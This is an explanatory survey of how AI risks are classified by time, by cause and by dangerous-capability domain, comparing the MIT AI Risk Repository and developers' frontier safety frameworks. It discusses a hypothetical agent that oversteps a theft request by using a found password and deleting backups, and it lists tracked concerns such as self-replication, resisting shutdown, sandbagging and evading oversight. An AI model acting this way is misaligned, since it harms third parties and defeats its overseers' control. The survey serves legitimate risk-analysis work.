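# Classifying AI risk by dangerous-capability domain

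## Sorting AI risks by time, by cause and by dangerous capability

A classification of AI risks sorts the ways artificial intelligence could cause harm. AI developers use one to decide what to test before releasing a model, lawmakers use one to decide which models a rule covers, and researchers have used them to divide up their field. Some people sort by time, separating problems that exist today from those that more advanced systems may bring. Others use a cause-based taxonomy, which sorts risks by who or what causes them, whether on purpose, and when. Since 2023 the leading developers have mostly sorted by capability domain, an area of model ability, such as cyber offence, that they track because it could lead to severe harm. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI largely follows them in its four specified risks. Developers can test a model's abilities before releasing it, which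 they can't do for the timing of a harm or the motives of the person who causes it.

### One risk on three axes

Suppose a person with little training in biology wants to make a known pathogen and uses a language model as a tutor.

This case is plainly nearer in time than it was. In September 2023 Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, wrote that the systems of the day might offer bioweapon information that no search engine would turn up, but too unreliably to be useful. Two years later, novices still got little help from models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 4 of 77 people with a model completed the core laboratory steps for producing a virus, compared with 5 of 76 with only the internet. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts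 and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Even with good advice, a novice is still a long way from producing a finished virus. Companies now also act against related cases. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked trained scientists, rather than novices, in September.

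By cause, the case counts as human misuse, since a person intends the harm and uses the model as a tool. If an AI agent pursued the same plan for its own ends and hired people online to do the bench work, the cause would be misalignment, because the model would be acting on aims that its makers never intended. An agent that couldn't do the bench work itself might still carry out the plan. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that a user, a crowdworker or another AI system can sometimes supply an ability that the model lacks.

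The capability classification is the same in both stories, because each requires a model that can plan the biological work correctly and work out why a step failed. A tester can look for that ability without knowing who will use it. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it, that it is misaligned, or both.

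Harm is the resulting damage, here illness and death. A model's capability is what it can do when testers draw out its full ability, and its propensity is what it tends to do when several options are open to it. A model that refuses every question about pathogens has a low propensity to help, but it may still have all the capability a novice needs, because a clever prompt or a little further training can remove the refusal. To account for this, Anthropic's 2023 policy counted an ability as present if extra training and tooling could bring it out for less than 1% of the model's total training cost.

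Affordances are what a model's setting lets it do, which depends on its tools, its network access, the number of its users and the degree of oversight. A model poses a much bigger problem if it is on a public website and has a browser and the means to place orders than if only fifty vetted virologists can reach it, through a research login and with no web access, even though its capability and propensity are the same in both settings.

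A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a given actor or model could cause a given harm. Anthropic (2024) listed the parts in a later version of its policy as actors, attack pathways, "model capability bottlenecks" and types of harm. For the novice, the actor is one person without laboratory experience, and the pathway runs from getting materials through growing cells and producing virus to spreading it. The bottleneck is the step that people with only a search engine cannot complete, and identifying it is useful because it shows what to test. There may be several bottlenecks. In the trial of mid-2025 models, about 80% of the model users who stayed to the end learned to culture cells, but hardly anyone finished the whole sequence.

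Analysts can start with a catastrophe and ask how a model might help cause it, or start with a model's ability and ask what might go wrong, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The report is from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### Why the split between near-term and long-term risks lost favour

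Around 2020, many researchers identified with one of two camps. The near-term camp worked on data privacy, algorithmic bias and self-driving car accidents, and the long-term camp worked on AI that might one day match or surpass people. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, had already called it a mistake to see a gulf between the two sets of issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, then distinguished four questions that the labels combine: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how large they are.

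The answers to these questions can differ. A biased algorithm in use today could deepen inequality for generations, so its technology is near-term but its effects are long-term. Treating the questions as one also led people to argue about different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. As Prunkl and Whittlestone recount, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never relied on superhuman AI coming soon.

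The expected dates have also shifted. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that as late as 2021 forecasters tended to put the decisive breakthrough decades away, but by 2024 many put it within ten years. Häggström argues that calling something "long-term" when leading experts think it may happen this decade invites confusion, and that the field should drop the terms. The novice's pathogen shows the same problem on a smaller scale. In about three years it has moved from long-term towards near-term, although neither the harm nor the person causing it has changed.

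Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, call the division into short-term and long-term camps "arbitrary and unnecessary". They recommend ordinary risk management, in which an organisation places each risk on a grid of likelihood and impact. Bias would rank as very likely but less severe, and runaway AI as unlikely but enormous in impact. The grid is more useful than a date because a manager can use it to decide whether to tolerate a risk, treat it, pass it on or stop the activity. However, it requires an estimate of likelihood, and nobody has a good one for the novice. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that risk estimates for frontier AI remain mostly qualitative.

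The dispute continued after the terminology changed because it is about priorities, which relabelling the risks could not settle. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) still lists as a main obstacle to cooperation the complaint that worry about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now.

A date also gives a developer very little to act on. Suppose everyone agreed that a novice will be able to make a pathogen with a model's help in 2028. A company would still not know what to test now, or which result should delay a release. In its statement for the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Anthropic instead described an "if-then structure", under which a company holds back if its model shows certain dangerous capabilities, until it has safeguards to match. This approach doesn't require forecasting when the condition will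 be met, but someone has to define the condition exactly, and several groups tried to do so during 2023.

### The capability lists of 2023

Shevlane and colleagues published theirs in May. They worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and a handful of non-profit institutes. They wanted tests of both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do, but their table of nine entries covers only capabilities.

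On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). In the White House text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies committed to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to bring out a model's flaws), with particular attention to five subjects. On 19 September Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the first frontier safety framework from a major developer. A frontier safety framework is a published policy on which severe risks a company tests for and what it does at each level of model ability.

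President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, and gave three examples of such tasks. A new order rescinded this definition on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

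OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* appeared last, on 18 December 2023. It has four categories, each with four levels of risk. OpenAI had drafted the list of categories for the UK summit that autumn, with "autonomous replication and adaptation" instead of model autonomy.

The table gives the entries mostly in their authors' words. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials.

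| List | Entries | Where the novice with a known pathogen falls |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May | Cyber-offense; deception; persuasion and manipulation; political strategy; weapons acquisition; long-horizon planning; AI development; situational awareness; self-proliferation | Weapons acquisition: the model gives "actionable instructions" for a bioweapon |
| White House, July | "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks"; "cyber capabilities"; "system interaction and tool use"; the capacity to "self-replicate"; "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination" | Systems that "lower barriers to entry" for weapons development |
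| Anthropic, September | "Misuse", for example for CBRN or cyber threats; "autonomy and replication" | Misuse, if the model substantially raises the risk above that from search engines and textbooks |
| Federal Register, Executive Order 14110, October | CBRN weapons; "powerful offensive cyber operations"; "evasion of human control or oversight" | "Substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" |
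| OpenAI, December | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy | High risk if basic training in the field is enough; critical if anyone at all could do it |

Weapons, cyberattack and some form of escape or self-replication appear in every row, but the five sources were not independent. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic helped to write the May paper, and both companies signed the July commitments. The White House negotiated those commitments and later issued the executive order, whose interim list of test results for companies to report repeats four of the five July subjects in slightly different words and omits bias. The agreement is evidence of what a fairly small group of people worried about in 2023, though they may well have been right.

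The lists follow different principles. Anthropic's two headings are causes of harm, with abilities listed under them. Either somebody misuses the model, or the model does damage although "no one deliberately intends to misuse" it. The executive order is the strictest about capability, because its definition covers a model even when the developer has added safeguards to stop users reaching the dangerous abilities. The definition leaves out propensity. Yet until officials had worked out technical conditions, the duty to report depended on training compute rather than capability. It applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data.

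OpenAI was the most candid about why it drew its categories as it did, and its reasons mostly concern workload. Fine-tuning a model for one field may bring out its worst ability there, specialists can build the tests for their own subject, and a safeguard aimed at one field disrupts less than a general one. The company wrote that the risks interact, that the grouping served "operational efficiencies", and that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Because it wanted a minimal set of "tripwires", it put deception under persuasion and AI research under model autonomy, while Shevlane and colleagues give deception and AI research their own entries. A new list could divide the categories differently without contradicting any finding about AI. However, it could miss risks that fall between categories, and Shevlane and colleagues argue that the worst scenarios combine several capabilities.

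These lists cover only extreme harm. Anthropic had in mind thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Shevlane and colleagues tens of thousands of deaths or comparable losses. Shevlane and colleagues also left out structural risks, which depend on how AI interacts with society, economics and politics, because testing a model reveals less about them. Anthropic likewise considered only direct damage, leaving out broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part. Both called the omitted risks important. Limiting the lists to what model tests can measure is a defensible way to choose what to test, but it makes them a poor guide to which risks matter.

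### Two meanings of "domain"

The word "domain" causes a good deal of confusion here. In a taxonomy of harms, such as the one in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large database of published AI risks, a domain is a kind of damage: privacy, say, or misinformation. A capability domain is a kind of ability. The White House list of July 2023 ran the two together, with "cyber capabilities" a few lines above bias and discrimination. OpenAI's vocabulary has since become clearer. The 2023 framework had "Tracked Risk Categories", while the 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, introduces its tracked categories as areas of "frontier capability". (Persuasion is no longer among them, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains.)

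A quick way to check whether an entry names a capability is to put "the model can" in front of it. A tester can try to confirm that "the model can find and exploit flaws in software." Privacy doesn't fit this form, because a privacy entry has to describe who was harmed and how.

Capability domains and harm domains also don't match one to one. Skill at cyberattack may lead to stolen medical records, which is a privacy harm, or to a power cut, which isn't. Misinformation may come from a highly persuasive model, or from a weak model that gets the dose of a medicine wrong because it lacks ability. Shevlane and colleagues put that second sort of failure outside their scope and left it to ordinary tests of accuracy. Someone who copies "misinformation" from a harm taxonomy into a capability list, and then looks for the level of ability at which it becomes dangerous, will miss the weak model.

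## How to classify a risk by its cause

Classifying risks by cause helps people decide who should act. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write letters in a bank's name, the police and the chatbot's operator can intervene. If the chatbot repeats a prejudice from its training data, the people who train and test it have to fix it. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 published documents and sorts them both by cause and by harm.

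### Three questions about each risk

A coder takes a risk as worded in its original source and answers three questions. Whose decision or action causes the risk? Is the harm an expected outcome of pursuing some goal? Does it occur before or after deployment? Deployment means use by the public rather than only by developers. The coder gives exactly one answer to each question, choosing from two main answers and "other", which covers mixed and vague cases.

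| Question | Answer | Example | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | Someone chooses poor training data or misuses a model | 38% |
| | AI | A system generates harmful content | 42% |
| | Other | People or AI could exploit a flaw in the software tools | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | Someone programs a system to deceive | 35% |
| | Unintentional | A system picks up a bias from incomplete data | 35% |
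| | Other | A privacy breach that could happen either way | 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment | Coding errors leave a model open to attack | 13% |
| | After deployment | People misuse a released model | 62% |
| | Other | Both training and running a model use energy | 25% |

The risk of a novice making a known pathogen is easy to code. The coder first writes the risk as a sentence: "A person uses a language model's advice to produce a virus." The person decides to produce the virus, so the entity is human. The person means to produce it, so the intent is intentional. The person needs a model that is already available, so the timing is after deployment. This combination is the most common in the database, with 18% of all coded risks. Unintentional harms that an AI system causes after deployment, such as a chatbot giving the wrong dose of a medicine, are second at 14%.

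However, the answer depends heavily on how the risk is worded. If this one had been worded "AI could develop a bioweapon", a coder following the same rules would have recorded AI as the entity. In the database's category for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, coders named humans as the cause of 76% of the risks. In the category for AI "possessing dangerous capabilities", which also includes weapons development and cyber-offence, they named AI as the cause of 90%. They recorded AI as the only entity for the risks in the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, although that paper allows for human misuse as well as misalignment. So the split between human and AI causes partly reflects how people write about AI.

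### Building the database

Slattery and colleagues searched an academic index and seven preprint servers in April 2024. They also followed citations to and from the documents they had chosen and asked experts what was missing, which brought the total to 17,288 records. Software ranked the search results by likely relevance, and two reviewers worked through them until relevant ones stopped turning up. In all, the team screened 7,945 of the 17,288 records, assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43. Later recommendations from experts had added another 31 by December 2025.

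The team wanted broad classifications of AI risk, so it left out documents about a single industry or a single kind of risk. Even a good, detailed study of one danger would not normally qualify. The team also left out documents in languages other than English. The database includes three successive taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and it counts an idea again each time the same group repeats it.

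Coders assigned causes to 1,480 of the risks, or 86%. Most of the other entries either contained too little information or weren't risks, such as one that read only "Governance - Regulation".

Three authors did the coding, with one person coding each risk and discussing it with the team where necessary. Nobody measured how often two coders would have chosen the same answer. The paper's two agreement figures are for decisions about which documents to include. Two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 records (91%) in a trial, and later on all of the full texts they both checked (100%). Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that coding everything twice would have reduced errors, and that they have not tested whether outsiders can apply the codes reliably.

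Without that test, the gap between 42% for AI and 38% for humans is too small to mean much. Anyone adopting the codes should have two people code the same sample separately and compare the results before counting anything.

### The harm taxonomy

For the second classification, by harm, the team started with the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which has six areas of risk from language models, and changed it whenever risks didn't fit. One author tried it on 100 risks. Many had no obvious place, especially failures of AI systems, attacks on them, and poor governance, so the team added a seventh domain and several new subdomains. After another 100 risks, the team reworded the labels to cover AI other than language models. The same author then coded the remaining 577 risks that were in the database then.

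A late change separated AI that pursues its own goals from AI that has dangerous capabilities. The original entry had combined propensity with capability.

The finished taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and coders placed 1,506 of the risks in it. The largest domain is AI system safety, failures and limitations, with 26% of risks. Socioeconomic and environmental harms account for 19%, malicious actors and misuse for 16%, discrimination and toxicity for 14%, and privacy and security for 13%. Human-computer interaction, which includes relying too much on AI, accounts for 7%, and misinformation for 5%.

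A risk may belong to several domains, as AI-written disinformation does, but the coder has to choose the most relevant one. The median document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and the maximum is 20. Only 7% of documents mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems.

People who cite a subdomain should give both its name and its number, because the paper and the project's website number two of them differently. Fraud is 4.2 and cyberattack is 4.3 on the website (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*), but the paper swaps these numbers.

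### When a model does more than the user asked

In a harder case, a user tells an AI agent to break into a rival firm's server and copy its customer list. The agent copies the list, finds a password, uses it to enter the rest of the network and deletes the backups to avoid detection. The firm, which supplies hospitals, can't ship anything for a week. The user wanted the list stolen, but nobody asked the agent to disrupt the firm's shipments.

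The timing is open to interpretation. The harm comes after deployment, but a coder who thinks the developer trained the agent to finish tasks at any cost could reasonably trace the cause to a time before deployment.

The entity is harder to classify. The user started the attack, and the agent chose the steps that did the most damage. Under the Repository's rules, the entity is "other" because the harm comes from the interaction between the two. That label is correct but not very informative, since "other" also includes every risk whose authors never specified a cause.

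Intent is even harder to classify. The shutdown was unintentional if we consider the user, who was pursuing a goal but didn't expect it, and intentional if we consider the agent, which deleted the backups as a step in its plan and could foresee the effect. The definition of intent allows both answers because it doesn't specify whose goal and whose expectation count. The team apparently switched from the makers' point of view to the system's. In an early version, a system that became dangerous on its own counted as unintentional. In the finished database, coders marked 52% of the risks from AI pursuing its own goals as intentional and only 14% as unintentional.

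It helps to split the case into two risks. "A user employs an agent to steal records" is coded as human, intentional and post-deployment. "An agent with a limited task causes damage that its user did not request" is a separate risk, which different people can prevent. Most coders would probably list AI as the entity for the second risk, but the Repository's definition of human causes includes choices such as the developer's decisions about how to train the agent and what it could reach on a network.

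A coder who asks "human or AI?" has to pick one, but this harm needed both. A coder can turn almost any AI-caused risk into a human-caused one by going one step further back in the chain of causes, and can find an AI action in nearly every misuse, such as writing the malicious code, by going one step forward. One expert who reviewed a draft of the scheme objected to the word "actor", arguing that people use guns to kill but guns are not actors. The team changed the word to "entity", but a coder still has to decide where in the chain to stop. A working risk list is better if it records every contribution the harm depended on and names the person or organisation who could have changed each one.

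### Other ways of dividing causes

The Repository's causal questions grew out of an older scheme in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), which classifies how an AI system comes to be dangerous. It defines eight pathways by combining two stages, before and after deployment, with four causes: on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, when the system changes itself. The environmental pathways include exotic cases, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a computer's memory and an AI arriving in a signal from extraterrestrials.

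Yampolskiy considered deliberate malice the worst danger because a malicious designer can build in all the other kinds of fault. He admits that most of the problems fitted more than one pathway, and he put each under the one where it seemed most likely to occur. Slattery and colleagues separated intent from cause before they coded anything with the grid. When they tried the grid on real entries, they found "cause" too broad to code and replaced it with "actor", which they later renamed "entity".

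*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, as many analysts did at the time, tends to identify only the last step in a chain of causes. One of its examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

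Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a structural perspective on how incentives and surroundings lead people into risky choices. AI can also alter those surroundings. If it helped a state find another state's hidden missile submarines, both sides might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even though nobody had misused the AI and it had worked perfectly. It follows from their argument that a risk's cause is probably structural if one person behaving differently would not reduce the risk much.

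Accident, misuse and structure can overlap, though people often treat them as separate categories. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes. Negligence is also hard to place, and calling an event an accident doesn't settle whether anyone was at fault. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter puts negligent but unintended catastrophes between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing.

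Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, made fault the basis of their classification. They borrowed the method of fault trees, in which safety engineers start from a failure and divide it into conditions that together cover every possibility. Their tree has up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the AI:

1. Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating it? If not, the type is diffusion of responsibility.
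2. Did the creators expect a major effect on society? If not, the harm was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, it was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, the type is willful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a state? If so, it is state weaponization, and otherwise criminal weaponization.

The first question is the main improvement on Yampolskiy's grid, which Critch and Russell point out assumes that a system's creators share one intention. No single creator's intention explains the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Critch and Russell also acknowledge that covering every case is easy and proves little, since sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would do the same.

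But the tree's questions are about creators, and in the novice's case it is a user who intends harm. Suppose the model's developer has published a policy on bioweapons. The developer expects a substantial risk and intends no harm, so if we read the tree literally, it belongs under willful indifference, along with a company that ignored every warning for profit. The tree needs a question about users, and probably another about what the developer did to reduce the risk.

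*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) uses a simpler grouping, the one governments are most likely to encounter. The countries at the 2023 UK summit mandated the report, in which more than 100 experts synthesise the evidence on general-purpose AI. Its three categories are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks, malfunctions include unreliability and loss of control, and systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy (IISD, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*).

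The report's grouping resembles misuse, accident and structure, but its third category, systemic risk, describes how widely the harm spreads through society rather than the incentives behind it. (The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" for a legal category with a different meaning.) The three headings are easy to remember, which may matter more than a clean division in a document that ministers have to read.

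Applied to the two cases, the five schemes give these results:

| Scheme | Novice makes a pathogen with a model's advice | Agent goes beyond the theft its user requested |
|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Human, intentional, after deployment | Entity "other"; intent depends on the point of view |
| Yampolskiy | On purpose, after deployment | On purpose for the theft; by mistake or independently for the shutdown |
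| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Misuse and accident, with structural causes if competition led the developer to skip safeguards |
| Critch and Russell | Willful indifference, if the developer expected a substantial risk | The same, on the same condition |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malicious use for the theft, malfunction for the shutdown |

### Keeping causes apart from harms

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) make a different criticism of the Repository in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. They argue that its harm taxonomy is not cleanly separate from its causal taxonomy, because some of the "harms" are causes. Their example is the domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations. A system failure is a cause of harm, and the harm itself might belong under another domain, such as discrimination or privacy.

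The criticism is right, and it applies beyond their example, since "Malicious actors and misuse" and "governance failure" are also causes. This weakens one of the Repository's more attractive uses, comparing causes across domains. Coders marked 82% to 89% of the risks in the malicious-actor subdomains as intentional, but that is nearly true by definition, so we learn little about the world from it.

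Gipiškis and colleagues propose two new taxonomies, one of which contains only harms. Direct harms come from an AI system's outputs or actions and include operational failures, dangerous content, damage to society and violations of rights. "Negative externalities", such as pollution from mining or electricity use, come from making and running AI.

The other taxonomy describes sources of risk along five dimensions. Three come from the Repository, with the useful additions of "combination of humans and AI" under entity and "partially intentional" under intent. The fourth separates isolated failures from those in which several parts each work as designed but interact badly, as in the flash crash. The fifth separates harm that requires an AI capability, such as designing a new bioweapon, from harm caused by an inadequacy, such as a self-driving car's failure to recognise an object.

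A coder could now classify the case of the agent that shut down the medical supplier as "combination" and "partially intentional", which is clearly better than "other". The coder would still need a separate mark for sources that don't specify the cause, or vague entries would soon collect under the new answers too.

Their harm list is also mixed, since it includes autonomous weapons and deception, which are ways of doing damage rather than kinds of damage. Gipiškis and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious best way to arrange a long list of risk sources, and that completeness matters more than organisation.

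### What the codes can count

Once a team has coded its risks, it can count how often the literature discusses each cause. Anyone worried about accidents or theft inside a laboratory may want to look again at the low share for risks before deployment, 13%. But how often people describe a risk is a poor guide to how often it happens.

Simon Mylius used the Repository's questions to automatically code incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. Of 988 incidents, the coding classified 699 (71%) as caused by AI and 281 (28%) as caused by humans, whereas the two causes were almost equally common in the literature. 97% of the incidents occurred after deployment.

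Real incidents may differ from the ones that researchers write about. The automatic coding may also have applied "human" only to deliberate misuse, since 283 incidents fall under malicious actors and 281 have a human cause. Similar totals don't prove that these are the same incidents. If they mostly are, a developer's careless choice of training data has been coded as an AI cause, although the written definition counts it as human.

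The codes are more useful for assigning work on a single risk. For intentional misuse, Gipiškis and colleagues suggest rules on acceptable use and, for riskier models, checks on who the customers are. Where AI triggers the harm, they suggest human oversight. Slattery and colleagues go further and suggest that regulators use the share of entries under each cause, with training requirements for the risks that humans cause and technical standards for the 42% that AI causes. The shares can't support this use because an entry about plagiarism counts as much as one about a pandemic. The 42% could be most of the danger or very little of it.

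An early reviewer wanted the team to record severity and probability, because policymakers need them. The team left both for future work, and the database still has neither. The codes also don't include a level at which a developer should stop. The novice's case would have had the same code in 2023, although models give better advice now.

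## How developers choose which capability domains to track

Developers have to judge severity early because each domain they track requires a threat model, tests to run on each major new model, and safeguards ready in case a model does well on those tests. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, sets out five conditions that a risk must meet before the company tracks it.

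A capability that creates such a risk becomes a Tracked Category, with thresholds at which OpenAI has to strengthen its safeguards. If a capability could contribute to severe harm but doesn't meet the conditions, OpenAI may make it a Research Category. The company then studies the capability and works on ways to measure it, but sets no thresholds.

### The five criteria

For OpenAI to track a capability domain, the risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A novice who wants to make a known pathogen is a convenient example for explaining these criteria, because it is close to the case OpenAI had in mind for its lower biological threshold.

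OpenAI considers a risk plausible if it can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm, even if the steps are unlikely. The novice's case qualifies because a model might supply the missing laboratory advice. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar condition, which it calls credibility. It acknowledges that developers have little evidence about these pathways, so they must allow for realistic advances in AI without becoming too speculative, but it gives no rule for telling realistic advances from speculative ones.

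A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for harm. A virology exam, though easy to run, meets this condition only if the models that score well could also help someone doing laboratory work. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of weapon development, from idea to release, and include questions on what to do when a laboratory procedure goes wrong. The company is less strict about chemical weapons. It prioritizes biological tests, because biological weapons could do more damage, and uses the results to rate both fields together. A model that was much better at chemistry than at biology could therefore get too low a rating.

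OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Model Forum puts large-scale economic damage at tens of billions of dollars, and notes that under the UK's National Risk Register, an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. A cyberattack that cost $60 billion and killed nobody would therefore be catastrophic under the UK register but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that it addresses lesser harms elsewhere.

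The criterion applies to the worst outcome a capability could plausibly lead to, not the typical one. The agent that stopped a medical supplier's shipments for a week did not cause enough harm to meet it, but the same skill used against hundreds of hospitals at once might, so OpenAI tracks cybersecurity.

"Net new" is the hardest of the five to apply. The outcome must be one that could not have been achieved at the same scale, by the same kind of actor or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. States have made biological weapons without AI, but a biological weapon made by a novice would still count as net new. An analyst can therefore make almost any harm count as new by describing the actor as unskilled enough and the budget as small enough.

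The fixed date is still a sensible choice. If the baseline were the best model already on the market, each release would make the next one look harmless. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" in its discussion of threshold baselines, but adds that a fixed baseline may hold back a careful company while others go ahead. OpenAI allows for a moving baseline at a later stage. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, provided that it announces the change, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other developer.

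The last criterion covers harms that are either instantaneous or irremediable. The pathogen could meet it even though an epidemic takes weeks to spread, because people may have no workable way to stop it. The Frontier Model Forum justifies a similar condition by saying that such harms give developers too little warning to react. A harm that builds up slowly and that a government could reverse once it noticed would not meet the criterion, however large it was. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it didn't fit the criteria.

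### How much the criteria settle

OpenAI chooses which capabilities to track through what it calls a "holistic risk assessment". It says only that it "may decide" to track a capability that presents a real risk of severe harm. It draws on its own research and, where it sees fit, on outside experts, industry bodies and the US government. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models.

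OpenAI's decision to make AI self-improvement a Tracked Category in 2025 shows the judgement involved. OpenAI argues that if a model speeds up AI research, capabilities might advance too fast for its oversight to keep up, with severe consequences that are hard to predict, even though the speed-up itself doesn't injure anyone. The 2023 framework covered self-improvement under model autonomy, together with two other abilities that OpenAI has now made Research Categories. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The other is autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model keeps itself running, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources.

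OpenAI held these two back because their threat models weren't mature enough. This is a little odd, because the threat model for a domain it does track has "hard-to-predict" consequences and doesn't sound very mature either. Ease of measurement may partly explain the difference. A company can measure how much a model speeds up its own researchers, but it can't safely let a model loose to find out whether it survives. Google does something similar, using information about its own progress in AI research, alongside formal tests, to judge how close a model is to the threshold.

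### How other developers decide

OpenAI says it drew partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework for its criteria. Two months later the Frontier Model Forum, to which both companies belong, published four features that make a risk suitable for a frontier safety framework: heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and "velocity and irreversibility". These correspond closely to all of OpenAI's five criteria except measurability.

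The forum names advanced autonomous behaviour as one of three domains on which its members are reaching consensus, while conceding that such risks are "entirely novel" and lack established ways to assess them. Anyone who insisted on a good test before tracking a domain would have to leave this one out. The forum also has a reason for its choices that isn't among the four features. It observes that countries generally acknowledge these extreme risks, while culture may affect how people see other kinds of harm from AI. That must appeal to an industry body whose members sell in many countries, but it doesn't show which harms are worse.

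In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google says it identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimal set of capabilities the model would need. It calls this set a Critical Capability Level. For a novice trying to cause an outbreak, an analyst would work back from the outbreak to the laboratory bottleneck and set the level at the ability to help the novice get past it.

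Google identifies a domain and sets its threshold in the same exercise, whereas OpenAI first decides whether a domain qualifies. Google's method is more useful for working out what to measure, but OpenAI's criteria are easier to challenge, because an outsider can ask which condition a missing domain failed. Google explains its choice of domains more loosely, as the areas where early research suggests that significant or severe risks "may be most likely to arise", and says it is still looking for others.

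Both approaches require someone to have thought of the path to harm. The Frontier Model Forum lists the usual ways to identify such paths: forecasting studies, expert surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies. Some developers also look at how people use their models after release, which may reveal dangers that these methods missed.

### What is on the lists

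The table compares three developers' lists with the domains that the Frontier Model Forum found in its members' frameworks.

| Source | Version and date | Main domains | Other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Research Categories: long-range autonomy; sandbagging; autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
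| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Misuse: CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation. Separately: machine-learning research and misalignment | Lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for CBRN and for machine-learning research and misalignment |
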